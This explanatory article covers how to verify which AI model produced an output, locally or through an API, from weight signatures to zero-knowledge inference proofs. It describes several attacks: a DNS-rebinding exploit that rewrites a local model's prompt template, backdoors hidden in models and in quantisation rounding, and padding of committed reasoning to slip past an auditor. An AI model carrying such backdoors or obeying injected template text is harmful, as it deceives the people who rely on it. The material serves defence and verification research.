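# Verifying AI model inference: your own machine versus a remote service

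## Who runs the model, who must be convinced, and of what

Inference is running a trained AI model on an input to produce an output. Verifying inference means getting evidence of which model produced a particular output, from what input, and who could read that input along the way. This evidence is needed because generated text ordinarily carries no trace of its origin. A reader can judge whether a summary is good, but can't reliably tell from its quality whether a cheap or an expensive model wrote it.

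The operator controls the machine and software that run the model. The publisher trained and released the model. A prover supplies evidence about a run, and a verifier checks that evidence. One party can hold several of these roles.

A hypothetical clinic uses a language model to shorten long referral letters from other doctors to half a page each. The model is Gemma 4 31B, which Google released with open weights, so anyone may download and run it. Months later, an insurer disputes a claim. A summary left out an earlier heart operation, and the insurer wants to know which model wrote it.

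### From weights to an answer

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, about 31 billion in this case. Software splits the prompt (the input text) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At a high temperature setting, unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

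The prompt is usually longer than what the user typed. Developers and operators put a system prompt with standing instructions before the user's text, and a template wraps both. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. The template of Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the day's date, so test runs before and after midnight had different inputs. As a result, answers that would otherwise have matched diverged for up to 37.6% of prompts.

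Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. Google estimates that loading Gemma 4 31B takes about 70 gigabytes of memory with 16 bits per weight, 35 with 8 bits and 17.5 with 4. The smaller copies cost less to run and are generally somewhat less capable. Google also publishes 4-bit versions that it trained to lose little quality, so the name "Gemma 4 31B" can legitimately refer to several different sets of weights.

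A clinic without suitable hardware can send its letters to an API (application programming interface), an internet address that accepts a prompt and returns an answer, usually at a price per token. Aggregators such as OpenRouter pass requests on to many competing operators. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 endpoints that sold Gemma 4 31B through OpenRouter. Two advertised 16-bit weights, five 8-bit and five 4-bit, and four stated no precision. At least five ignored the temperature the client requested. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used request logs from late 2025 and found that operators' list prices for a given open-weight model stayed fairly close together, while speed, maximum prompt length and error handling differed much more.

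Resellers add another party between the customer and the model provider. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the term "shadow APIs" for services that sell access to proprietary models using their own credentials and do not document where the requests go. On a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the three resellers they tested. A drop that large shows that the customer is getting something other than the official service, but it doesn't identify what.

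### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short value. With the widely used SHA-256, that value is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same value, changing one bit gives an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the publisher posts the hash of its weights, the clinic can check its roughly 60-gigabyte download by hashing it and comparing the result with the posted hash.

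A commitment uses the same idea to fix data without revealing it. The clinic could hash a summary together with a random number, give the insurer the hash on Monday and reveal both the summary and the number on Friday. The insurer can then check that the summary has not changed since Monday. Until Friday, the random number prevents the insurer from working out the summary by testing guesses against the hash. For large data, the owner can build a Merkle tree by hashing every block, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one value remains. The owner can later reveal a single block without revealing the rest. A company can also commit to its model's weights while keeping them secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes that operators publish one commitment covering weights, number formats, hidden prompts and the sampling rule.

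A commitment cannot show where the data came from. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on CoIn, a scheme for auditing hidden reasoning, the intermediate text that some models generate and that operators bill for without showing it. Under CoIn, the operator commits to the reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens, and an auditor samples blocks to see whether they look relevant to the answer. Hoque and colleagues padded the reasoning with repeated copies of itself before committing to it. The commitment was valid, and the token count rose by 1,469% on average without detection.

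To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that message. Software companies sign their programs this way. As Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *VET Your Agent*, this authenticates a program before it starts but doesn't show what a dishonest machine owner does afterwards. An operator could also sign each answer along with a statement that Gemma 4 31B wrote it. Song sees little value in such receipts because they come from the party that might be cheating. They are still of some use, because a false receipt is signed evidence against the operator if the truth comes out.

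So the clinic can confirm that it holds Google's file and can show that a summary's text hasn't changed, but still have no evidence that the file produced the summary. That evidence requires an inference proof (a cryptographic proof that the output follows from committed weights) or an attestation (a hardware-signed report of the code a protected machine has loaded). For a call to somebody else's API, a web proof can at least show that a named server sent a given response.

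### Three questions, four cases

Any demand for evidence raises three questions: who controls the machine, who must be convinced, and what the claim is.

The insurer's question covers several claims. The first is that the summary came from the stated model, with specific weights at a specific precision. The second is that the model received the whole letter, because if page one never reached the model, leaving it out of the summary isn't the model's error. The third is that the filed summary matches the model's output, since someone at the clinic may have edited it before filing. The patient is also concerned with confidentiality, meaning who could read the letter during this process. Confidentiality needs separate evidence, because an operator can run the right model on the right letter and still keep a copy, and nothing in the summary would show it.

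The other two questions, control and conviction, combine into four cases:

| Case | Who controls the machine | Who must be convinced | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The user | The same user | The clinic checks the model on its own server |
| Owner to stranger | The prover | An outsider | The insurer asks about a summary from the clinic's server |
| Service to client | A remote operator | The client | The clinic asks what its API provider ran |
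| Client to third party | A remote operator | An outsider to whom the client reports | The insurer asks about a summary the clinic got from an API |

In a self-check, the clinic both runs and verifies the model, so the operator isn't trying to fool the verifier. The clinic's technician wants to know that the download is intact and that the program loaded the right file. Mistakes and malware are still possible, but the technician can inspect everything.

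The same freedom becomes the problem when an owner has to convince a stranger. Grigor and colleagues assume a fully malicious "host", their term for the operator, who can replace models, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and disclose results selectively. Selective disclosure is easy to overlook. A clinic could generate twenty summaries with Gemma 4 31B and file only the one that best suits its claim, and that summary would still be genuine model output.

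A client of a remote service knows what it sent and what came back, but not which model ran, what the operator did to the prompt first, or who kept a copy. It can do little about this alone. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the operator without the operator's cooperation.

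When a client such as the clinic reports a remote API's answer to a third party, the client could have forged the answer, or the API's operator could have swapped the model. Evidence against one kind of fraud does little against the other. Grigor and colleagues design their system for this situation, but they assume that the API behaves as specified and that only the party that calls it and passes on its answers might cheat. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to stop people from impersonating their own automated agents. An insurer who asks which model wrote a summary also needs evidence that the operator didn't swap the model, and their system doesn't provide it.

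### "Local" and "remote" depend on the verifier

Local inference runs on a machine controlled by the party that uses the output, and remote inference runs on someone else's machine through an API. Users can change anything on their own machines. That control makes a user's own machine the safest place to run a model when the user is the verifier, but the least credible when the user has to prove the result to someone else. For example, if a clinic runs a model on its own server and has to convince an insurer of the output, the server is a remote machine to the insurer, and the clinic has money at stake in the answer.

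Moving the work to an API can therefore weaken the clinic's assurance and strengthen the insurer's. A large operator has no interest in this patient's claim, so if the insurer can get a record of the call that the clinic had no chance to alter, that record is stronger evidence than the clinic's own log. But the operator could save money by running a cheaper model, so the record is better evidence of what the summary said than of which model wrote it.

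Some arrangements are neither clearly local nor clearly remote. Zhou and colleagues describe dedicated deployments, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. If the clinic rents a server, it administers the software while the hosting company has physical possession of the hardware. The insurer distrusts the clinic and the clinic may distrust the hosting company, so an arrangement that satisfies the insurer may not satisfy the clinic, or vice versa.

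### How an operator can save money by cheating

Model substitution, which means serving a cheaper, compressed or altered model under the name of the one requested, is the best-known cheat, but there are others. Song lists seven that are realistic for an operator who holds the full weights:

- Substituting a smaller, distilled or older model, perhaps only when the servers are busy.
- Quantising the weights, or the stored intermediate results, below the advertised precision.
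- Leaving out part of the computation, for instance by skipping layers or, in a mixture-of-experts model (which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token), by using fewer of them.
- Truncating the context, so that the model never processes some of the prompt.
- Changing the hidden configuration, with a different system prompt or a lower limit on reasoning.
- Accepting unchecked drafts. In speculative decoding a small model proposes tokens and the large one checks them. The operator skips the check.
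- Replaying a stored answer to an identical or similar request.

Truncation would explain the clinic's missing heart operation fairly well. If truncation was the cause, "Gemma 4 31B" would be a correct but useless answer to the insurer's question.

An operator can also overcharge without changing the answer. It can pad hidden reasoning or, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, report a split with more tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes a simple algorithm that raised charges by up to 11.2% on one small Llama model while reporting only plausible splits. Hoque and colleagues reached 50.85% against a statistical auditor, in a setting where the user could read all of the reasoning.

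Mei and colleagues study partial substitution, where an operator cheats by using a cheaper model for only some requests, say one in ten. The operator saves less this way, but no single response reveals the substitution, and a clinic that tests its provider with a handful of letters may well see only answers from the promised model.

A discrepancy found by a verifier is not proof of bad faith. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) notes that gateways, which relay requests to several vendors, may impose length limits below what the model can handle. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that ordinary maintenance can change what runs under a model's name while the operator believes that it has served the same model throughout.

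### Why honest runs of one model differ

Running the same letter through the same weights and comparing the results often fails as a check, because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also round, so in floating-point arithmetic $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$.

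Running a model involves sums with thousands of terms. A graphics chip (GPU) splits such a sum among its cores and then adds the partial results. The split can vary from run to run, which can slightly change the total. The effect is usually negligible, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and everything after that token may change.

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) measured how often this happens. One Qwen model, given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The main cause is server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits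 its sums. Horace He also found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical bits every time, which counts against the popular explanation that the differences come from cores finishing in random order. With software that keeps the order of the sums fixed at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

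Hardware can also change the results. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA chips. None of the seven gave identical bits on all three with NVIDIA's standard library, even at 32-bit precision, but all seven did with the researchers' own fixed-order software.

A verifier can re-run a request and require an exact match if it has the same model, software and type of device as the operator, and the software keeps the order of addition fixed at every batch size. However, *DiFR* (2025) points out that real deployments often mix software and GPU types. If an insurer re-runs the clinic's letter months later on other hardware, a word-for-word match over half a page is strong evidence, but a difference that appears after a few sentences is hardly evidence of anything.

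A workable definition of honest service therefore needs a tolerance. Zhou and colleagues require, for every prompt $x$ in the workload,

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x)).$$

Here $S(x)$ is the distribution of outputs from the service, including hidden reasoning, and $M^*(x)$ is the distribution from the model in the contract. $D$ is an agreed measure of distance between the two, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance for harmless numerical differences. The second condition requires the charge $c$ to equal the published price $\pi$ of the tokens $\tau_S(x)$ that the service actually consumed.

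The choice of $\epsilon$ matters a great deal, and arithmetic alone does not settle it. An 8-bit copy of Gemma 4 31B also shifts the output distribution. Song counts 8-bit serving as cheating if the operator advertised 16-bit weights, while Mei and colleagues consider an endpoint honest if it openly advertises 8-bit weights. A clinic's contract that names only "Gemma 4 31B" does not specify whether the weights are 8-bit or 16-bit.

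## Running the model on your own machine

If the clinic downloads Gemma 4 31B and runs it in its own office, it chooses between 8 and 16 bits when it picks which file to load. The technician also writes the system prompt, sets the temperature and decides whether the software keeps a log. No other company reads the letters. Nobody gains by swapping in a cheaper model at busy hours, because the clinic both runs the model and uses its output. The clinic needs no proof of what ran because it can check its own machine.

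That is the strongest argument for local inference, and people who build the alternatives accept it. Bednar, who wrote a tool for encrypting prompts to a remote service, ranks the ways of getting private answers from a model in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. The user's own hardware comes first as the "cleanest trust model", above attested machines and well above a provider's promise not to log.

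With local inference, the model also stays the same until the clinic replaces the file. The clinic can re-run a disputed letter under the original conditions if it keeps the file, the software version and the machine, and if the software always adds numbers in the same order.

All of this assumes that the machine runs what the technician thinks it runs. The clinic controls the machine, so it can check this, but someone has to do the check.

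### The weight files

Google (2025) described models as "an uninspectable collection of weights", sometimes with arbitrary code attached. Nobody can tell by looking at a 60-gigabyte file of numbers that an attacker has altered some of them. Comparing the file's hash with a reference hash reveals the change, but only if the reference hash comes from a safe source. If the user copies it from the download page, an attacker who has taken over that page can replace both the file and the hash. A signature is better protection, because the attacker would also need the publisher's private key.

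The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for such signatures, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The publisher hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and ships the signature as a separate file. The user's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The manifest can include the configuration and the tokenizer (the file that maps text to tokens) as well as the weights, which is useful because a changed tokenizer can spoil the output even if every weight is correct. NVIDIA signs each model version in this format.

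IBM tells users who want to check its Granite models to first make sure that the weight files have downloaded completely and that nobody has added, removed or modified anything in the folder. They then run a command that takes the signature, the identity they expect behind it (an IBM email address), and the service that vouches for that identity. Users have to specify the expected identity because anyone can sign a file, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that IBM signed the model. The OpenSSF format also permits self-signed certificates and bare keys, but users then have to get the publisher's public key through some other trustworthy route.

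A valid signature shows that the files came from the expected source and have not changed since they were signed, but it does not show how the publisher trained the model.

### Quantised copies

The clinic's machine may not have enough memory for the 16-bit weights, and a 4-bit copy made by a stranger may be the easiest to find. Conversion changes the weights, so the copy has a different hash and the publisher's signature on the original doesn't cover it. The clinic can avoid relying on the stranger by using Google's own 4-bit version, or by verifying the original and converting it itself.

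Converting a model file yourself doesn't fully protect you if the original came from someone untrustworthy. Suppose the conversion rounds each weight to the nearest whole number. Then 1.6 and 2.4 both become 2, so many different originals produce the same converted file. An attacker could start from a 4-bit model that misbehaves and adjust the full-precision weights, within the ranges that round to the same values, until the full-precision model behaves well. Formats that keep fewer bits have wider ranges, which give the attacker more room. A user who tested the original, found nothing wrong and converted it would produce the misbehaving model, so tests should use the converted file that will be run.

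### The template and the engine

The template that wraps the prompt is an easier target than the weights because it is short, readable text. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes such an attack, devised by the company Oasis Security. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's open-source package for running AI agents in a sandbox, and it can use Ollama, a program for running models locally. In the vulnerable setup, NemoClaw started Ollama so that it accepted connections on every network interface without a login.

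The attack begins when the user opens a malicious web page. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's server and then switches to the user's machine, a trick called DNS rebinding. The browser still treats both as the same site, so it lets the page send commands to Ollama. One command rewrites the template to add the attacker's text to every system message. The text remains across conversations, even when the agent supplies its own system prompt.

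The attack can leave the weights unchanged, so a check of the weight file alone would still pass. It has a similar result to a dishonest operator's hidden configuration changes, but an outsider makes the changes on the user's own machine. Oasis Security tested the full attack chain on macOS with Firefox. NVIDIA has fixed the problem on macOS and Linux but has only added a warning for the Windows installation. Nobody had reported a real attack by August 25, 2026. The defence is to compare the template in use with the publisher's and to repeat the comparison later, since a check on installation day would miss this attack.

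The inference engine, the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, can also be attacked. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports ten vulnerabilities in the engine llama.cpp, including critical memory-safety flaws, which let an attacker use crafted input to read or overwrite memory that should be out of reach. An engine has the prompt, the weights and the answer in memory, so an attacker who takes it over can read or change them even when the hashes are correct. Keeping the engine up to date therefore matters as much as verifying the weights.

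### Servers open to the internet

Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, and its local interface requires no login. This is safe until someone makes the server reachable from outside. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) explains that anyone on the internet can then list, use, load, copy or create models on it. The server is easy to expose by mistake because Ollama's own example for Docker, a common tool for packaging software, opens the port to the outside. A rule in the Linux firewall tool ufw doesn't close the port, because Docker routes traffic around that firewall.

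The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on November 10, 2026. Of these, 4,209 (54.8%) had signs of outside interference in their model lists, and on 1,817 someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address. The names "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus" appeared on 1,190 servers. Ollama can't run those closed models locally, so the entries were presumably small models under borrowed names. A name in a local model list is therefore no better evidence of which model is running than a name on an API's price list.

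Rapid7 also found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model with the suffix ":cloud". These models run on Ollama's remote servers, so a technician who picks one sends the letter to another company, even though the program they are typing into runs on the clinic's machine. Ollama has a setting that turns the cloud features off, and a clinic that chose local inference for confidentiality should use it.

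KIberblick warns that Ollama versions before 0.17.1 also have a vulnerability, CVE-2026-7482, that lets outsiders read the contents of an open server's memory. At a clinic, that memory could include parts of patients' letters.

Estimates of how many people make this mistake vary widely, partly because they count different things. Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). "AI endpoint" is a broad label, so this isn't a count of unprotected models. In a similar count, the scanning company Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, but 113,926 of them ran n8n, a workflow automation tool that connects to models but isn't one itself (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*).

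Counts limited to Ollama are more useful here. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* mapped reachable Ollama servers in collaboration with Censys. TechInformed reports a total of 175,108 hosts over 293 days. That is far above Rapid7's figure, but it includes every host that appeared at any time in the period. The researchers made 7.23 million observations, an average of about 25,000 a day, so they saw at most that many hosts on a typical day.

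A reachable server may also fail to respond. The security company Intruder sent "Hello" to over 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied. These scans can't measure what share of local installations is exposed, because they can't detect a properly closed server. They do show that thousands of people share control of their own machines with strangers.

### What control of the machine cannot reveal

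Suppose the clinic has verified the signature, converted the weights itself, compared the template and closed the port. It now knows that it runs exactly the model the publisher released, but not whether the publisher, or someone with access to the training, built in a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it tell any applicant how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

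In formal terms, dishonest training produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a backdoor key $bk$. Anyone with the key can turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

where the two possible outputs are $1$ and $-1$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results of this kind, which differ in what the investigator may examine. One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, so that inputs with a valid hidden signature activate the backdoor. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the clean and altered classifiers differ. This guarantee does not rule out that a local user, who can also examine the weights, could find the backdoor.

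The other result does cover a user who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training, and otherwise follows the prescribed procedure. Detecting the backdoor would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard, one about lattices and the other about finding a planted pattern in a random graph. Gemma 4 31B is a deep network that generates text, so the result doesn't establish that its weights could contain a provably undetectable backdoor. But if those problems are hard, no efficient test can find backdoors in every kind of model.

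Defences that don't require detecting a backdoor also have limits. The clinic could train the model a little further to try to disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoor can survive this. They also analyse adding random noise to the input, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

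*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat for attackers whose secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attacker needs the training process to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding a key in one way that was learnable and another that was hard to learn. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together with the learnable key, and both stayed at chance with the hard one.

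This should reassure the clinic only a little. The proof applies only if the defender already has representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the clinic has none. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or choose the randomness in training, as a malicious publisher could.

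An attacker could send the clinic a trigger in a referral letter, since outside doctors write these letters. Moving to an API wouldn't help, because the same weights would have the same backdoor. The local setup has one advantage here, because the model only produces tokens. If no other software acts on them, a backdoor can falsify a summary but can't send the letter anywhere.

### The price

Bednar puts the cost of two DGX Sparks, small NVIDIA computers for running AI models, at roughly $10,000. Together they can run a model of over 200 billion parameters. Bednar expects the hardware to feel dated after two years. Over that period, the cost is about $417 a month, or $460 to $480 with electricity, whether or not the machines are busy. DeepSeek's open-weight models cost well under $1 per million tokens through an API. Bednar estimates that the hardware pays for itself only above half a billion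 tokens a month, a load at which these machines would become slow because they don't handle many simultaneous requests well.

The clinic's model is much smaller, so one of the two machines should be enough, at perhaps $230 a month. If the clinic shortens 100 letters each working day and each takes 5,000 tokens, it uses about 11 million tokens a month. Even at $1 per million tokens, an API would charge only $11. The clinic would therefore pay about $220 a month more, plus the technician's time, for confidentiality and control, which may well be a reasonable price for a medical practice.

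Running a model locally also limits how capable it can be. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and a machine that fits on a desk can't run the largest open models. This may hardly matter for shortening letters, but harder work can require a closed model. Publishers of closed models don't release the weights, so customers can't run these models themselves and have to rely on evidence about somebody else's machine.

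### Why the owner's certainty does not transfer

The clinic can know that Gemma 4 31B wrote the disputed summary, about as surely as anyone can know what a computer did. But it can't prove this to the insurer, because whoever controls the machine can type some text, save it as the model's output and produce a log to match. The clinic could let the insurer's expert inspect the server, but the expert would see it as it is on the day of the visit, which may not be how it was when the summary was written.

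Suppose the model did mention the heart operation and someone at the clinic deleted the sentence. The clinic would rather blame the software, and its records would look the same as if the model had omitted the operation.

Because the weights are open, the insurer could run the letter through its own copy of the model if the clinic discloses the letter, the template and the settings. A word-for-word match would all but rule out a summary written by a person, but a different summary would be inconclusive, because the same model can produce different text on different hardware. The insurer would then need evidence that the clinic could not have faked, such as an inference proof or an attestation from hardware that resists tampering even by an owner who can open the case.

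## Proving the computation with cryptography

With an inference proof, the clinic would send the insurer the summary and a proof file, and a program on the insurer's computer would check that the summary follows from the committed weights and the letter. The check takes far less computation than running the model. To make a file that passes the check for a summary that doesn't follow from them, the clinic would have to break the cryptography or be extremely lucky.

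Cryptographic proofs are appealing because they require the insurer to assume little. Solberg (2026) argues in *Sable* that, unlike trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties and statistical fingerprints, a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone. Anyone can check it at any later time, without the weights. Song objects to attestation because it moves the insurer's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. With a proof, the insurer doesn't have to trust the operator or the chip maker. The same check also works wherever the machine is, whether the summary comes from the clinic's back room or a large operator's data centre.

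### From weights to a proof

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes a procedure that other systems follow in outline. If the clinic is the prover, it goes like this:

1. The clinic or the publisher posts a commitment to the weights.
2. The clinic runs the model on the letter and keeps the intermediate results of every layer. This record is the trace.
3. Software turns each layer into equations that hold only if the layer's output follows from its input and its weights.
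4. The clinic produces a proof that its trace satisfies the equations.
5. The insurer checks the proof against the commitment, and checks that the trace ends in the summary it received.

Wang proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes. The proof for layer 10 must start from the hash that layer 9's proof ended with, so the clinic can't give layer 10 a different input. Because the proofs are separate, many machines can work on them at once.

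Gemma 4 31B has public weights, so the insurer can compute the commitment from Google's file and compare it with the provider's. With a closed model, the commitment shows only that the same weights produced every answer, and somebody else has to vouch for what those weights are.

Many of these proofs are zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns only that the statement is true. An operator can prove that it ran a closed model without revealing the weights. In Wang's system, the prover can also hide the prompt from the verifier, who sees only a commitment to it. The clinic could prove to the insurer that the model produced the summary, without showing the patient's letter.

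### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a matrix product much faster than it can compute one. The method is Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

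The prover supplies $AB$. The verifier picks a vector $r$, here $(1,1)$, and computes $ABr$ in two ways. Multiplying $B$ by $r$ gives $(11,15)$, and multiplying $A$ by that gives $(41,93)$. Multiplying the claimed $AB$ by $r$ also gives $(41,93)$. If the prover had changed the last entry from 50 to 51, the claimed matrix would give $(41,94)$, and the verifier would reject it.

The verifier only multiplies matrices by vectors. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the test takes 75 million.

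The verifier must choose $r$ at random, and only after the prover has fixed its answer. A prover who knew that $r$ would be $(1,1)$ could change 50 to 51 and 43 to 42, and the second row would still add up to 93. Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, keeping only remainders after division by $p$. If the verifier draws the entries of $r$ at random from these $p$ remainders, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion but draws its random challenges from a set of about $2^{124}$ values.

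The insurer isn't present when the clinic makes the proof, so it can't supply a random challenge. Instead, the clinic hashes everything it has committed to so far and uses the result as the challenge, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. If the clinic changes its answer, the challenge changes too. But a dishonest clinic can keep trying new answers until it gets a challenge it can pass, so each attempt must have only a tiny chance of success.

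### Sumcheck

Freivalds' test requires the verifier to hold both matrices, so an insurer would need all the weights, which the owner of a closed model won't share. The sumcheck protocol removes this requirement. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about the numbers at a single random point.

The last entry of $AB$ is a short sum, $3\times6+4\times8=50$. Let $a(x)=3+x$, which equals 3 at $x=0$ and 4 at $x=1$, and $b(x)=6+2x$, which equals 6 and 8. The prover sends their product as a polynomial:

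$$g(x)=a(x)\,b(x)=18+12x+2x^2.$$

The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=18+32=50$. Then it picks a random $x$, say 5, and computes $g(5)=128$. This equals $a(5)\times b(5)=8\times16$, as it must if the prover was honest.

A prover who claims that the entry is 51 has to send a false polynomial, such as $18+13x+2x^2$, because the true one doesn't add up to 51. At $x=5$ the false polynomial gives 133, but the correct value is $8\times16=128$, so the check fails. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so when $x$ is picked at random from billions of possible values, a false claim will almost certainly be caught.

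Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. To check a whole matrix, the verifier first combines the matrix's entries using random multipliers, much as in Freivalds' test, and then needs only one sumcheck.

At the end, the verifier needs two values, one that depends on the weights and one that depends on the layer's input. The prover obtains the value for the weights from the commitment, with a short proof that it is correct, and the verifier never sees the weights. The value for the input becomes a new claim about the previous layer's output. Sable works backwards through the model in this way, from the answer to the prompt, and only needs to hold one layer's data in memory at a time.

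Because the proof works with remainders, a prover could replace a number with another that has the same remainder, and every equation would still hold. Modulo 7, for example, 50 could be replaced with 1. Sable's prime is much larger than 7, but the sums in a language model are also large. By Solberg's count, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of the prime. Sable therefore also proves limits on the size of the numbers, so that two values with the same remainder must be equal.

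### Lookups for everything else

Some steps need more than addition and multiplication. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, needs exponentials, and normalisation needs square roots. Wang computes a table of 65,536 inputs and their outputs for each such function, and the proof shows that every pair the model used appears in the table. The average error for GELU, a function that many models apply to their intermediate results, was 0.026%. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, changed by less than 0.0001.

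A technique called LogUp, which Sable uses, can prove billions of lookups at once. Suppose that the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the prover looked up 4, 9 and 4 again. The prover states how often it used each entry, and the verifier checks the following equation at a random value of $X$:

$$\frac{1}{X-4}+\frac{1}{X-9}+\frac{1}{X-4}=\frac{0}{X-1}+\frac{2}{X-4}+\frac{1}{X-9}.$$

If the prover includes a made-up value of 5, the left side gains a fraction that nothing on the right can match. For pairs of inputs and outputs, the protocol first uses random multipliers to combine each pair into one number.

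Working with remainders also causes a problem here. If the prover looks up a made-up value, such as 5, exactly $p$ times, this adds $p/(X-5)$, which is zero modulo $p$ and so disappears from the equation. Large proofs have enough lookups for this to happen. Solberg's longest proof, of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model, involves about 700 billion lookups, while $p$ is about 2 billion. To prevent this, Sable splits the lookups into groups smaller than $p$.

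### From 13 billion to 400 billion parameters

zkLLM, a system from 2024, combined sumcheck with lookups and proved models of up to 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes per inference. NanoZK (2026) aims lower, at machines without a GPU. On a CPU, Wang proved one complete transformer block of width 128 in 94 seconds. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, has 12 blocks of width 768. Wang's figure of about 14 minutes for that model is a projection for a GPU, not a measurement.

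By December 2025, zkLLM had already handled models much larger than GPT-2, though a common view was that proofs were feasible only for models about the size of GPT-2. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. The obstacle was the amount of computation that proofs required, which has since fallen sharply.

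On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve. Its test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one GPU.

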